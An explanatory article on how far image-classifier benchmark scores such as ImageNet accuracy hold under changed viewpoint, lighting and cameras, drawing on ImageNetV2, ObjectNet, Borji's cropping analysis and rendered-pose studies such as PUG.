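# How far vision benchmark results hold under other viewpoints, lighting and cameras

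## What does accuracy on an image benchmark measure?

Image classification is the task of naming the main object in a picture. Researchers compare classifiers by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled photographs, and counting the correct answers. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet, consists of photographs that people put on the web. People choose what to photograph, pick an angle, look for enough light and usually rely on a camera that corrects many problems automatically. Viewing conditions include the viewpoint (the camera's position and direction relative to the object), the lighting, and the camera itself with its settings and processing. All of these may be different for a classifier that uses a cheap security camera near the ceiling of a warehouse at night, so a score based on ImageNet's photographs may not hold there.

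### Training and scoring a classifier

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a function that turns this grid into a list of probabilities, one for each of a fixed set of labels such as "teapot", "pickup" or "Persian cat". In modern classifiers the function is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

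Training sets the weights. For each training image, the program computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and it repeats this process over the whole training set many times. Nothing in the procedure refers to objects, angles or light. It adjusts the weights to use whatever pixel patterns lower the average penalty on the training photographs.

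Benchmarks score a model on photographs it was not trained on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most probable label is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five most probable. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate models that handle images, both measures became popular through the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), an annual competition that began in 2010.

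The competition's history explains why people give these numbers so much importance. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, so from 2015 onwards people sometimes called the winners "super-human". That comparison applies to the photographs in the test set, so it depends on how they were chosen.

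### How ImageNet's makers chose the photographs

To build the dataset described in *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) started from WordNet, a lexical database that groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. They searched for each set's synonyms on several image search engines. Since an engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, they also added words from the parent set ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. At the time, only about one in ten image search results matched the category.

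Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the candidate images next to a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and hard categories required more votes. For example, five votes might be necessary to confirm that an image shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm that it shows a cat. In an independent check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the images had the right label.

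*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query fixed each image's label before any worker saw it, and the workers only confirmed or rejected that label. A photograph therefore had to be published where a search engine would connect it with the category's name, and then a majority of workers had to recognise the object in it. Deng and colleagues told workers to accept images regardless of clutter or partly hidden objects, but a picture too dark or too oddly angled to recognise would probably still have failed the vote.

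*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition's dataset, which covers a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories and has about 1.28 million training images. The organizers collected more images in the same way and split them at random into a validation set of 50,000, with 50 per category, and a test set of 100,000, whose labels they kept secret. In papers today, "ImageNet accuracy" usually means top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

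### Which views people photograph

Psychologists knew long before ImageNet that people favour particular views of objects. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) recounts four experiments that Stephen Palmer, Eleanor Rosch and Paul Chase published in 1981. Participants rated twelve photographs of each familiar object, taken from different directions, described which sides they saw when they imagined a named object, and photographed the objects themselves. Their preferred view was consistent across these three tasks and usually a three-quarter view, which shows several sides at once. The researchers called it the canonical view. In the fourth experiment, participants named objects in photographs faster the closer the picture was to this view. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), the horse scored 1.60 from the side with a slight turn and 6.36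 from above, its least favoured view. Some objects are exceptions to the three-quarter pattern, such as clocks, which people prefer to see straight from the front (Konkle and Oliva, 2011, *Canonical Visual Size for Real-World Objects*).

Blanz and colleagues asked 64 participants to rotate three-dimensional computer models to the view they would put in a brochure. For a cow, cars and chairs, the chosen views formed a few tight clusters, with average camera positions only 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal. Among the objects whose viewing heights the experimenters plotted, participants chose views from below only for aircraft.

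These preferences were measured in a laboratory, and the photographs in a benchmark might not share them. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss tested whether photographs on the web do. They downloaded Google Images results for twelve categories from the 1981 experiments and sorted them by view by hand. In eleven of the twelve, the most frequent view was the canonical one or its mirror image. For the horse, it was the view with the second-best rating. They then used a partly automatic method to find the most common view in ImageNet's own images and found preferred views there too, usually the canonical ones. When they extended the search to hundreds of categories, most of them mammals, side or frontal views were the most common in more than 60% of the categories and off-axis views in about 20%. The favoured view is therefore not always the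 three-quarter view of the textbook account, but the clustering matters for a benchmark whichever view is favoured. The method identifies the most common view but doesn't count how many ImageNet photographs show an object from above or behind.

Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call such habits capture bias and give another example: almost all the mugs in Google's image results had the handle on the right. Objects in the ILSVRC photographs are also large. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the image in the average category, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark with 20 categories. Konkle and Oliva's experiments suggest one reason, since participants drew, imagined and preferred to see each object at a consistent size relative to the frame.

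The evidence on lighting is thinner because none of these studies measured it. The same habits make it reasonable to infer that web photographs tend to be well lit, since people delete pictures that came out black and cameras adjust automatically to avoid taking them. Researchers have since surveyed the camera settings recorded in training datasets.

Deng and colleagues built ImageNet to include varied positions, viewpoints, poses and backgrounds, and they tested for variety by averaging all the images in a category, pixel by pixel. Varied images average out to a grey blur, which compresses to a small file, while similar images leave a recognisable shape. For a handful of animal categories, ImageNet's averages gave smaller files than those of Caltech-101, an older dataset with tidier pictures. But any kind of variation produces blur, so a thousand side views of elephants would pass the test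 if the elephants appeared at different places in the frame and against different backgrounds. ImageNet can therefore be much more varied than earlier datasets and still contain few images of elephants from above.

### From the scene to the file

Viewpoint and lighting affect an image before the camera records anything. Each patch of an object's surface reflects some of the light that strikes it, depending on the material and the angle. The camera's position determines which patches are visible, how perspective compresses them and what lies behind the object. Turning the object changes its outline in the same way as moving the camera, but the background stays the same and the light falls on the object differently.

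The lens projects the scene onto the sensor. Its focal length sets how much of the scene fits in the frame. Its aperture, the opening that lets light through, also affects how much of the scene's depth is sharp. The shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor. Scene light, aperture and shutter speed together determine the exposure, which is the amount of light that reaches the sensor. Doubling the shutter time doubles the exposure but also increases the blur if anything moves.

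A sensor is a grid of small light detectors, and light arrives in separate photons at random moments. If a detector collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, or 1%; with 100 photons it is 10, or 10%. Raising the ISO setting brightens a dim picture but also amplifies the random variation, so the picture comes out grainy. In very bright light a detector fills up, and all parts of the scene above that brightness get the same value. In both cases, information about the object is lost before a classifier receives the image.

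The camera's software then processes the sensor's readings. Most sensors measure only one colour at each detector, so the software estimates the other two. It also corrects for the tint of the light, suppresses noise, sharpens edges, adjusts contrast and usually compresses the result to a JPEG file. Because phones handle these steps differently, two phones side by side, pointed at the same teapot, will produce different pixel values. Finally, the classifier's preprocessing typically shrinks and crops the image to a few hundred pixels on a side.

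### A score as a weighted average

A benchmark mixes photographs from many such conditions. If we sort the images by condition, the overall score is

accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of images in the condition × accuracy in the condition).

A hypothetical classifier gets 95% of objects right from the front and 60% right from above, and these are the only two views. On a benchmark where 5% of the images are from above, it scores 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%. If a camera is mounted so that half of the images are from above, the same classifier scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Each additional percentage point of images from above lowers its score by 0.35 points.

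The total score isn't enough to work out the accuracy under each condition. On the first benchmark, a score of 93.25% is compatible with any accuracy from above, because images from above make up only 5% of the total and can change it by at most five points. Accuracy from above could be zero if accuracy from the front were about 98.2%, or perfect if accuracy from the front were about 92.9%.

The classifier with the higher benchmark score can also be the less accurate one under a different camera. A second invented classifier is right on 92% of images from the front and 80% of images from above. It scores lower than the first on the benchmark (91.4% against 93.25%) but higher under the ceiling-mounted camera (86% against 77.5%). The two are equally accurate when about 13% of the images are from above.

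A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of images a model was trained or scored on and the mix it is now used on. Sometimes only the shares change, as in the example, but a shift can also add conditions that the benchmark lacked, and then the benchmark provides no value for a term in the formula. Ten viewpoints, five levels of light and five cameras make 250 combinations of conditions. A benchmark of 50,000 images, spread evenly across them, would have 200 images for each combination, or one for every five of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

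In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find cars, using one of six datasets at a time, and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain a car above those that don't. It averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The classifiers predate modern neural networks and learned from only 500 positive examples each, so the size of this drop is not a good estimate for current models. Averaging across datasets can also hide large differences between them. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on the other five datasets, but that average combines 76.7% and 61.0% on two easy datasets with scores between 8.9% and 11.8% on the other three.

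Those experiments changed more than the viewing conditions, because the datasets also differed in the scenes they covered, in what their makers counted as an instance of a category, and in the images without the object. Swapping datasets also could not reveal a habit that all of them shared, and Torralba and Efros suspected that photographers' habits might be shared in this way. Separating the effect of viewpoint from the other differences requires a test set with controls, such as *ObjectNet*, whose makers randomised backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints.

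### Three claims that people rest on a score

A benchmark score is strong evidence for the most modest claim, that the model will do about as well on new photographs of the same kind. If the 50,000 validation images are a random sample of such photographs, a score of 93.25% has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points. The main threat to this claim is overuse of the benchmark. Torralba and Efros describe "creeping overfitting", in which researchers gradually adapt their methods to the quirks of one dataset. Withholding the test labels is a partial defence. The modest claim is enough for some purposes. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that the goal of their competition was to estimate the content of photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation, and a program that sorts people's web photographs processes roughly the same mix of images it was scored on.

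A buyer of the ceiling-mounted camera needs to know whether the model will be accurate under other viewing conditions. The small standard error doesn't help, because it applies only to the benchmark's mix of conditions. The buyer needs the model's accuracy in each condition and how often each condition will occur. ImageNet's labels record the category and, for some images, a box around the object, but not the viewpoint, so the buyer can't work out the accuracy for each viewpoint from the published score. Even if someone sorted the validation images by hand and found that 5% were taken from above, there would be only two or three such images per category on average, too few to estimate each category's accuracy reliably.

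People also cite accuracy as evidence of what happens inside a model, for example that it has learned what a teapot is or that it recognises the same shape from every side. These are claims about the model's representation, the internal numbers by which it encodes an image, and often about invariance, meaning that those numbers or the answer stay the same when a given condition changes. Top-1 accuracy depends only on the final answer. A model could name a teapot correctly from the front and from above using two sets of patterns that share nothing but the label. It could also find boats by looking for water, an example that Torralba and Efros use. Cues such as the water are known as shortcuts, and they are one reason why a high score need not demonstrate the competence it seems to show. The organisers of ILSVRC added a task in 2011 that required the object's location, partly to find out whether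 algorithms had learned the object or its surroundings. A wrong answer does not show that the representation lacks invariance either, since a model may encode a teapot from above in much the same way as one from the front and still give the wrong label if the last step of the network separates the categories badly.

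## How much accuracy is lost when the photographs are taken differently?

A model can lose accuracy on new photographs even when nobody has deliberately changed the viewpoint, lighting or camera. Researchers need to know the size of this loss before they can attribute a lower score to the viewing conditions. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's validation set.

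### ImageNetV2

The team collected candidate photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, and kept to images uploaded in a similar period. As with ImageNet, Mechanical Turk workers picked out the images belonging to each category, here from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Every grid also included some original validation images, so the same workers judged old and new photographs together. For each of the 1,000 categories, the team then chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched the distribution among the original images. These 10,000 photographs make up ImageNetV2.

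Models lost about 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on a new set of 10,000 images. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, the widely used network ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model of the time from 82.9% to 72.2%. With that many images, the margin of error is at most about one point, so chance can't explain the drop.

One possible cause was overuse of the validation set, which Torralba and Efros had called "creeping overfitting". If that were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead they gained slightly more, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images were a little harder. To test how much the workers' votes matter, they drew three versions of the test set from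 the same pool of candidates. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original validation set.

| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

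The team checked the labels by hand in all three versions, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. That is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks of similar accuracy.

The first row is puzzling because models did much worse on the matched images, even though workers selected them slightly more often than the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the votes. Suppose 90% of all workers would select a clear image and 60% would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear, since they have already passed a vote, but only 30% of the raw Flickr candidates are. An image that gets eight votes out of ten then has about an 86% chance of being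 clear if it came from ImageNet, but only 41% if it came from Flickr. Pairing images with equal votes therefore selects new images that are less clear, on average, than the old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the Flickr candidates follow Beta(α, β), ImageNet's images follow Beta(α + 1, β), and n workers vote on each image, the matched set has the distribution

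n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (Flickr's distribution).

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, about 71% of this mixture has ImageNet's distribution and the other 29% still has the unfiltered pool's. The ImageNet share rises to 91% with 40 workers and approaches 100% as the number of workers goes to infinity.

They then collected fresh votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which reversed the earlier order. When they reweighted ImageNetV2 to match the original's selection frequencies, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remains even with 40 votes reduced it to 4.6 points by one statistical method and to 3.6 (± 1.5) by another. The last figure depends on the curves they fitted, but simple reweighting had already removed about half of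 the drop. They paid their workers more and screened them more carefully than Recht and colleagues had, so they also checked the explanation on the older votes. Matching with five votes per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause.

Another dispute is about images that show several things. A model that answers "mug" for a photograph of a mug and a teapot is marked wrong if the label is "teapot". Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, gave 315 models as many guesses per image as the image has valid labels, and they report that the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 shrinks substantially. In the annotations from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), nearly 48% of ImageNetV2's images have more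 than one valid label. But Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from 1,000 images of each set, of 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNetV2. If that estimate is right, the difference in shares can't explain much of the gap by itself. Even if models were 50 points less accurate on images with several labels, having 4.4 percentage points more of them would lower overall accuracy by only 2.2 points. The effect may also overlap with the one Engstrom and colleagues found, because workers may be less likely to select a picture in which the teapot is one object among several.

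None of these analyses sorted the photographs by viewpoint or lighting. Recht and colleagues suggest that unusual poses, object size and photographic filters may make some images harder, but they leave the question open. ImageNetV2 shows that a difference in how strictly people select the pictures can lower accuracy by more than ten points, so a drop in tests that do change the viewing conditions may partly reflect selection.

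### How ObjectNet's photographs came about

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied how objects were photographed. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app offered each worker a choice of object names, almost always without a picture, to avoid biasing the worker towards typical examples. The app then showed a rectangular block with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, rotating from an ordinary position to the required one. The block stayed on the screen while the worker aligned the real object with it and took the picture.

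The app randomly chose one of 50 rotations of the object, one of three camera positions (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom). Random assignment is meant to break the link between a category and its usual angle and surroundings, which a model could otherwise use as a shortcut. Some of the link remains because workers matched the rotations only to within about 20 degrees, some objects are hard to balance on their side, and workers held certain objects in their hands more often than others.

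The 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected ones showed a picture of the object on a screen instead of the object itself. The checkers had instructions to remove a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so that hard images would stay in. ObjectNet therefore differs from ImageNet in more than camera position, because a picture that most people would fail to recognise could enter ObjectNet but would probably have lost the vote for ImageNet. Given how the votes affected accuracy in ImageNetV2, some of the loss on ObjectNet probably comes from the lack of such a vote. Part of that loss is still an effect of viewpoint, since odd angles are one reason why people fail to recognise a picture.

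ObjectNet has 313 categories of movable household objects, and 113 of these categories are also in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks on the 113 shared categories, all trained on ImageNet and published between 2012 and 2018. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same categories in ImageNet. ResNet-152 named 29% of the ObjectNet objects correctly. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores did not narrow.

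Lighting and cameras also varied because the workers used their own phones in their own rooms. The team did not assign these conditions or label the images with them, and it named lighting as something to control in future versions. Poor light and cheap phone cameras therefore account for an unknown share of the 40 to 45 point drop.

### How much comes from viewpoint?

Every ObjectNet image is labelled with its assigned rotation, camera viewpoint and room, so Barbu and colleagues could compare ResNet-152's accuracy across these settings. They report that accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 20 points for rotation, 15 for viewpoint and 15 for room. They also report that using only the better settings mostly restores ImageNet accuracy.

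The team ranked the settings from best to worst separately within each category before averaging. The best camera position may be the side for a kettle and the top for a plate, so the 15-point gap for viewpoint is not the difference between two fixed positions, such as the side and the top.

Ranking also produces a gap by chance. The 113 shared categories have about 164 images each, or about 55 for each of the three camera positions. At 29% accuracy, a score based on 55 images has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of three scores will exceed the worst by about 10 points on average even if camera position makes no difference. For the four rooms, with about 41 images each, the expected gap is nearly 15 points. The average over all categories would be somewhat lower, because scores vary less in categories that the network almost always gets wrong, but chance could still account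 for much of the reported gaps for viewpoint and background. The rotation figure is also weaker because some categories had few or no images left at some rotations after the clean-up. Chance also undermines the claim that good settings restore the accuracy if the settings are chosen by looking at the results. The overall drop doesn't depend on any ranking, so none of this affects it.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which assigns the labels, on some of ObjectNet's images. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per category, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. We would expect a larger recovery if the earlier layers already separated the objects cleanly and only the last layer's boundaries were wrong. So the network probably represents these pictures poorly, though the experiment doesn't show whether the angle, the clutter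 or something else is responsible.

### Borji's objection

ImageNet's photographs often show one large object, while a picture taken in someone's kitchen may show a dozen. Borji argued in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that a network trained on pictures of single objects may fail on cluttered ones because of the other objects, whatever the angle. He drew boxes by hand around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and ran six networks on the boxed areas alone.

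Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points compared with the same networks on whole images. For bananas, it went from 26.88% to 70.3%. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), an extended version of the analysis, reports a smaller gain of 10 to 15 points over the published scores. The gain is smaller because Borji's own scores on whole images were lower than the published ones, possibly because Barbu and colleagues averaged over several altered copies of each image and he did not. He couldn't check because the original code wasn't available to him. He estimated that even if a gain of 30 points carried over in full to the best published result, accuracy on ObjectNet would still be at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet, and he concluded that ObjectNet is still much harder.

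Cropping doesn't change the viewpoint, so the accuracy it recovers must have been lost for other reasons. Part of the loss is due to clutter, but cropping also enlarges the object. Since networks shrink every picture to the same small size, an object that covers a tenth of the photograph gets about ten times as many pixels after a tight crop. The causes may also interact. A network might recognize a kettle that is either small or upside down, but fail when it is both. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the loss between viewpoint and clutter.

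The remaining 15 points don't measure the effect of viewpoint either. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, hands covering the object, a printer in dim light, objects that look unlike others in their category, and categories that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and dishrags. His comparison is also biased toward a smaller gap, because the ImageNet scores came from whole photographs. ImageNet's objects fill only about a third of the picture on average, so cropping those images too might raise their scores and widen the gap.

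Images from a camera in use don't come with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, so the accuracy lost to clutter matters in practice. Object detectors, which find the objects in a scene and draw the boxes themselves, also do worse on ObjectNet. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two detectors trained on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Their average precision, which requires both the right label and a well-placed box, fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on 29 categories of ObjectNet for one detector, and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other.

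Almost all of ObjectNet's objects count as large by COCO's definition, so COCO's large objects are a more informative comparison. The detectors scored 64.8 and 65.2 on COCO's large objects but 24.7 and 21.8 on ObjectNet's, a drop of at least 40 points each. Some of the drop is probably an artefact, because Borji boxed only one object per image, and a detector that correctly finds a laptop next to the labelled mug may lose precision. COCO's scores also cover 80 categories, while ObjectNet's cover 29. But the results don't support the idea that looking for the object first removes the difficulty.

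### How well people do

Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary human accuracy of about 95% on ObjectNet, from seven annotators, so the drop in model accuracy probably reflects the models more than the difficulty of the pictures. When people made consistent mistakes, the object was usually an odd example of its kind or was photographed from a viewpoint that hid its shape, such as a pencil seen from the end.

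The 95% isn't directly comparable with ResNet-152's 29%. The annotators answered which objects were present in the scene, so they could presumably name several, while top-1 accuracy allows one answer. Borji similarly argued that naming the contents of a room is a different task from recognising one isolated object. But the 66-point gap is so large that the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain most of it. ResNet-152 was also well below human accuracy on the top-5 measure, which allows more than one answer.

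People can also look at a strange picture for as long as they like. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) used viewing time to measure how hard an image is. They flashed images and asked participants to classify the object. An image's minimum viewing time is roughly the shortest flash after which people can recognise it, and a longer time means a harder image. According to The Decoder's *How one simple metric could change computer vision forever*, the images came from ImageNet and ObjectNet and the flashes lasted between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds.

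Viewing time measures how hard a picture is to recognise, which selection frequency can miss. A worker given the word "teapot" and unlimited time can confirm a teapot they would not have recognised at a glance. If a model fails on a picture that people recognise within 17 milliseconds, the picture contains enough information and the model has failed to use it. But if people need several seconds, even a model that matches people at a glance will score low on a test set full of such pictures. Comparing pictures from two test sets that need equal viewing times would therefore show how much of a drop in accuracy remains when the images are equally hard for people.

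### The gap for later models

The loss of 40 to 45 points was measured on networks from 2012 to 2018 that were trained on ImageNet, so it isn't a reliable estimate for current models. In 2023, Mayo and colleagues, four of whom had also built ObjectNet, wrote that models perform well even on datasets designed to challenge them with debiased images or distribution shift, but that people still outperform them. Many of the newer models had trained on far larger collections of web images.

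A newer model's ObjectNet score alone doesn't show how much of the original gap remains, because the score depends on how the model is tested. The original comparison used 113 categories and compared each network's ObjectNet score with its accuracy on the same categories in ImageNet. A model that matches images to text can be scored on all 313 ObjectNet categories without further training, since it only needs their names, but it then has more wrong answers to choose from. The choice of categories can change the score considerably. In the retraining experiment, with 16 images per category, ResNet-152 reached 45% on the shared categories and 28% on all 313, although most of the additional categories were also new to it. Subtracting either ObjectNet score from accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories would mix the effect of the photographs with the effect of the categories.

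Cropping also affects measured accuracy, as Borji's banana example shows, and so does training on ObjectNet's own images, which its licence forbids. The photographs are public, so they could also end up in a training set collected from the web. ObjectNet's makers put a one-pixel red border around every image so that people can recognise stray copies, and anyone testing a model has to remove the border first.

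## Which viewpoints make models fail?

ObjectNet's photographs combine odd angles with clutter, dim rooms and cheap phone cameras, so it is hard to tell which angles cause the errors. Researchers who study viewpoint on its own mostly use 3D computer models of objects, which a graphics program, or renderer, can turn to any angle without changing the background, lighting or distance.

### What turning an object does to its picture

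Noise slightly changes each pixel's value but doesn't move the object's outline or parts. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging blocks of 100 pixels makes it ten times smaller, so the shape can still be detected.

Turning an object in depth, so that one side moves towards the camera and another moves away, changes the image more drastically. Some parts that were visible become hidden behind the object, and no image processing can recover them. The parts that stay visible change their proportions. Ignoring perspective, an object of length L appears L × sin θ long, where θ is the angle between its long axis and the line of sight. An 80 cm baseball bat appears 80 cm long from the side, 40 cm at 30 degrees and 14 cm at 10 degrees. When it points straight at the camera, it looks like a disc, as many other objects do from some angle.

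An object can also turn within the plane of the picture, like a photograph hung crooked. This removes no information about the object, because every visible part stays visible and keeps its proportions. A network may still fail if it has learned to rely on wheels being at the bottom.

Yaw turns an upright object as if it stood on a turntable, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll tips it onto its side.

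### Rendered objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, which has 77.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, on rendered images of 30 objects from ImageNet categories. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were street objects such as traffic lights. To check that computer graphics alone didn't cause misclassifications, they first rendered the objects upright, at three distances and in yaw steps of 30 degrees. The network classified 83.23% of these images correctly.

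Alcorn and colleagues then chose the rotation, position and distance at random. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of the images. This figure also reflects distance, because many of the objects were far away and the correct answers came mostly from close ones. But rotation must have caused a large part of the loss, because the network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the network had recognised and changed one setting at a time. Turns as small as 8 degrees in pitch, 9 in roll or 10 in yaw could produce an error.

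Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the test on 38 networks newer than Inception-v3, which dates from the mid-2010s, and kept the distance fixed. They rendered 17 objects, chosen because ResNet-50, a standard network, named them correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. They turned each object about one axis at a time and placed it on two fitting backgrounds and a plain grey one. Beyond 10 degrees, accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average. The loss ranged from 14.5 points for the best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, to 45.5 points for the worst.

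All the networks did worst when the object had turned 90 degrees in depth. Accuracy recovered somewhat towards 180 degrees, probably because an object seen from a distance has the same outline from the front and the back, but mirrored. A quarter turn can change the outline completely. A tank tipped by 90 degrees shows its top or its underside, and the best network called it a shield.

The same network mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in poses that hid the hammer, and a person probably would have too. It also called a cannon a harp, and a bicycle a unicycle in many poses.

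For most networks, turning the object within the picture plane reduced accuracy almost as much as turning it in depth, so missing parts can't fully explain the errors. Weaker networks were more accurate when the background stayed upright while the object turned, but the best ones were more accurate when the whole picture turned. Abbas and Deny infer that the weaker networks benefit from recognising the upright background, while a mismatch between object and background makes the stronger ones less accurate.

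When they combined rotations about all three axes with changes in the object's size, accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points compared with ordinary poses. A simple rule predicted most of these results well:

accuracy when rotated and resized = accuracy when rotated × accuracy when resized.

A network that correctly classifies 80% of rotated objects and 90% of resized ones should therefore correctly classify about 72% of objects that are both rotated and resized. This helps explain the very low scores in the earlier experiment, where rotation, position and distance all changed at once. It also means a test that changes only one condition will overestimate accuracy if several change together in use.

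Abbas and Deny tested whether the losses carry over to real objects using CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around objects. On ten categories, average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on the same categories in ImageNetV2. Four networks trained on very large datasets had nearly the same accuracy on both. But someone walking around a chair films it upright and from roughly the same height, so the videos contain few of the views that caused the most trouble in the rendered images.

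### Tipping and turning

*PUG* (2023), from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, introduced a larger set of images rendered with a video game engine. One part of it, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories. The images vary one factor at a time: the object's pose, the camera's orientation, the background, the size, the surface texture or the brightness of the light. *PUG* tested 11 models, and the table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for four of them: ResNet-50, Swin, DINOv2 and CLIP. Swin is a network of the newer transformer type. DINOv2 is a visual encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for later tasks) trained without labels. CLIP matches images with captions.

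| Model | ImageNet | Object yaw | Object pitch | Object roll | Camera yaw | Camera pitch | Camera roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 38.1 | 33.1 | 26.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 45.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 52.3 | 39.8 | 35.7 |

All 11 models were most accurate under yaw, less accurate under pitch and least accurate under roll, whether the object or the camera rotated. This fits the way people take photographs, since web pictures show cars from the front, side and back but rarely on their roof. Rolling a camera about its line of sight hides no part of the object, yet it reduced accuracy more than yaw did. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on how familiar the view is as well as on how much information the picture contains.

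The gap between the ImageNet column and the others cannot be attributed to viewpoint alone. ResNet-50 scores 38% even under yaw, the mildest change, and part of that loss may come from the artificial images or the particular objects. Comparing the other columns with each other is safer, since they all use the same rendered objects. Changing the light's intensity gave the lowest scores, between 3.3% and 19.1%, but these scores depend on how extreme the seven chosen intensities were, just as the pose scores depend on the chosen angles.

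A high ImageNet score did not guarantee a high score in these tests. A transformer that scored 84.3% on ImageNet scored only 38.0% under object yaw, far below Swin. *PUG* reports no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and robustness. With only 11 models, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate one.

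### Searching for the worst view

All these tests sample viewpoints and report an average. Another approach is to search for views on which a model fails. Suppose a model recognises each of 100 objects from 99 out of 100 directions. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of objects it recognises from every direction, is zero.

Random sampling easily misses rare failures. If a model fails on one view in a thousand, 200 random views have about an 18% chance of including a failure. A search finds such views faster because it uses the model's output. It moves the camera a little, checks whether the probability of the correct label has dropped, and continues in the directions that lower it.

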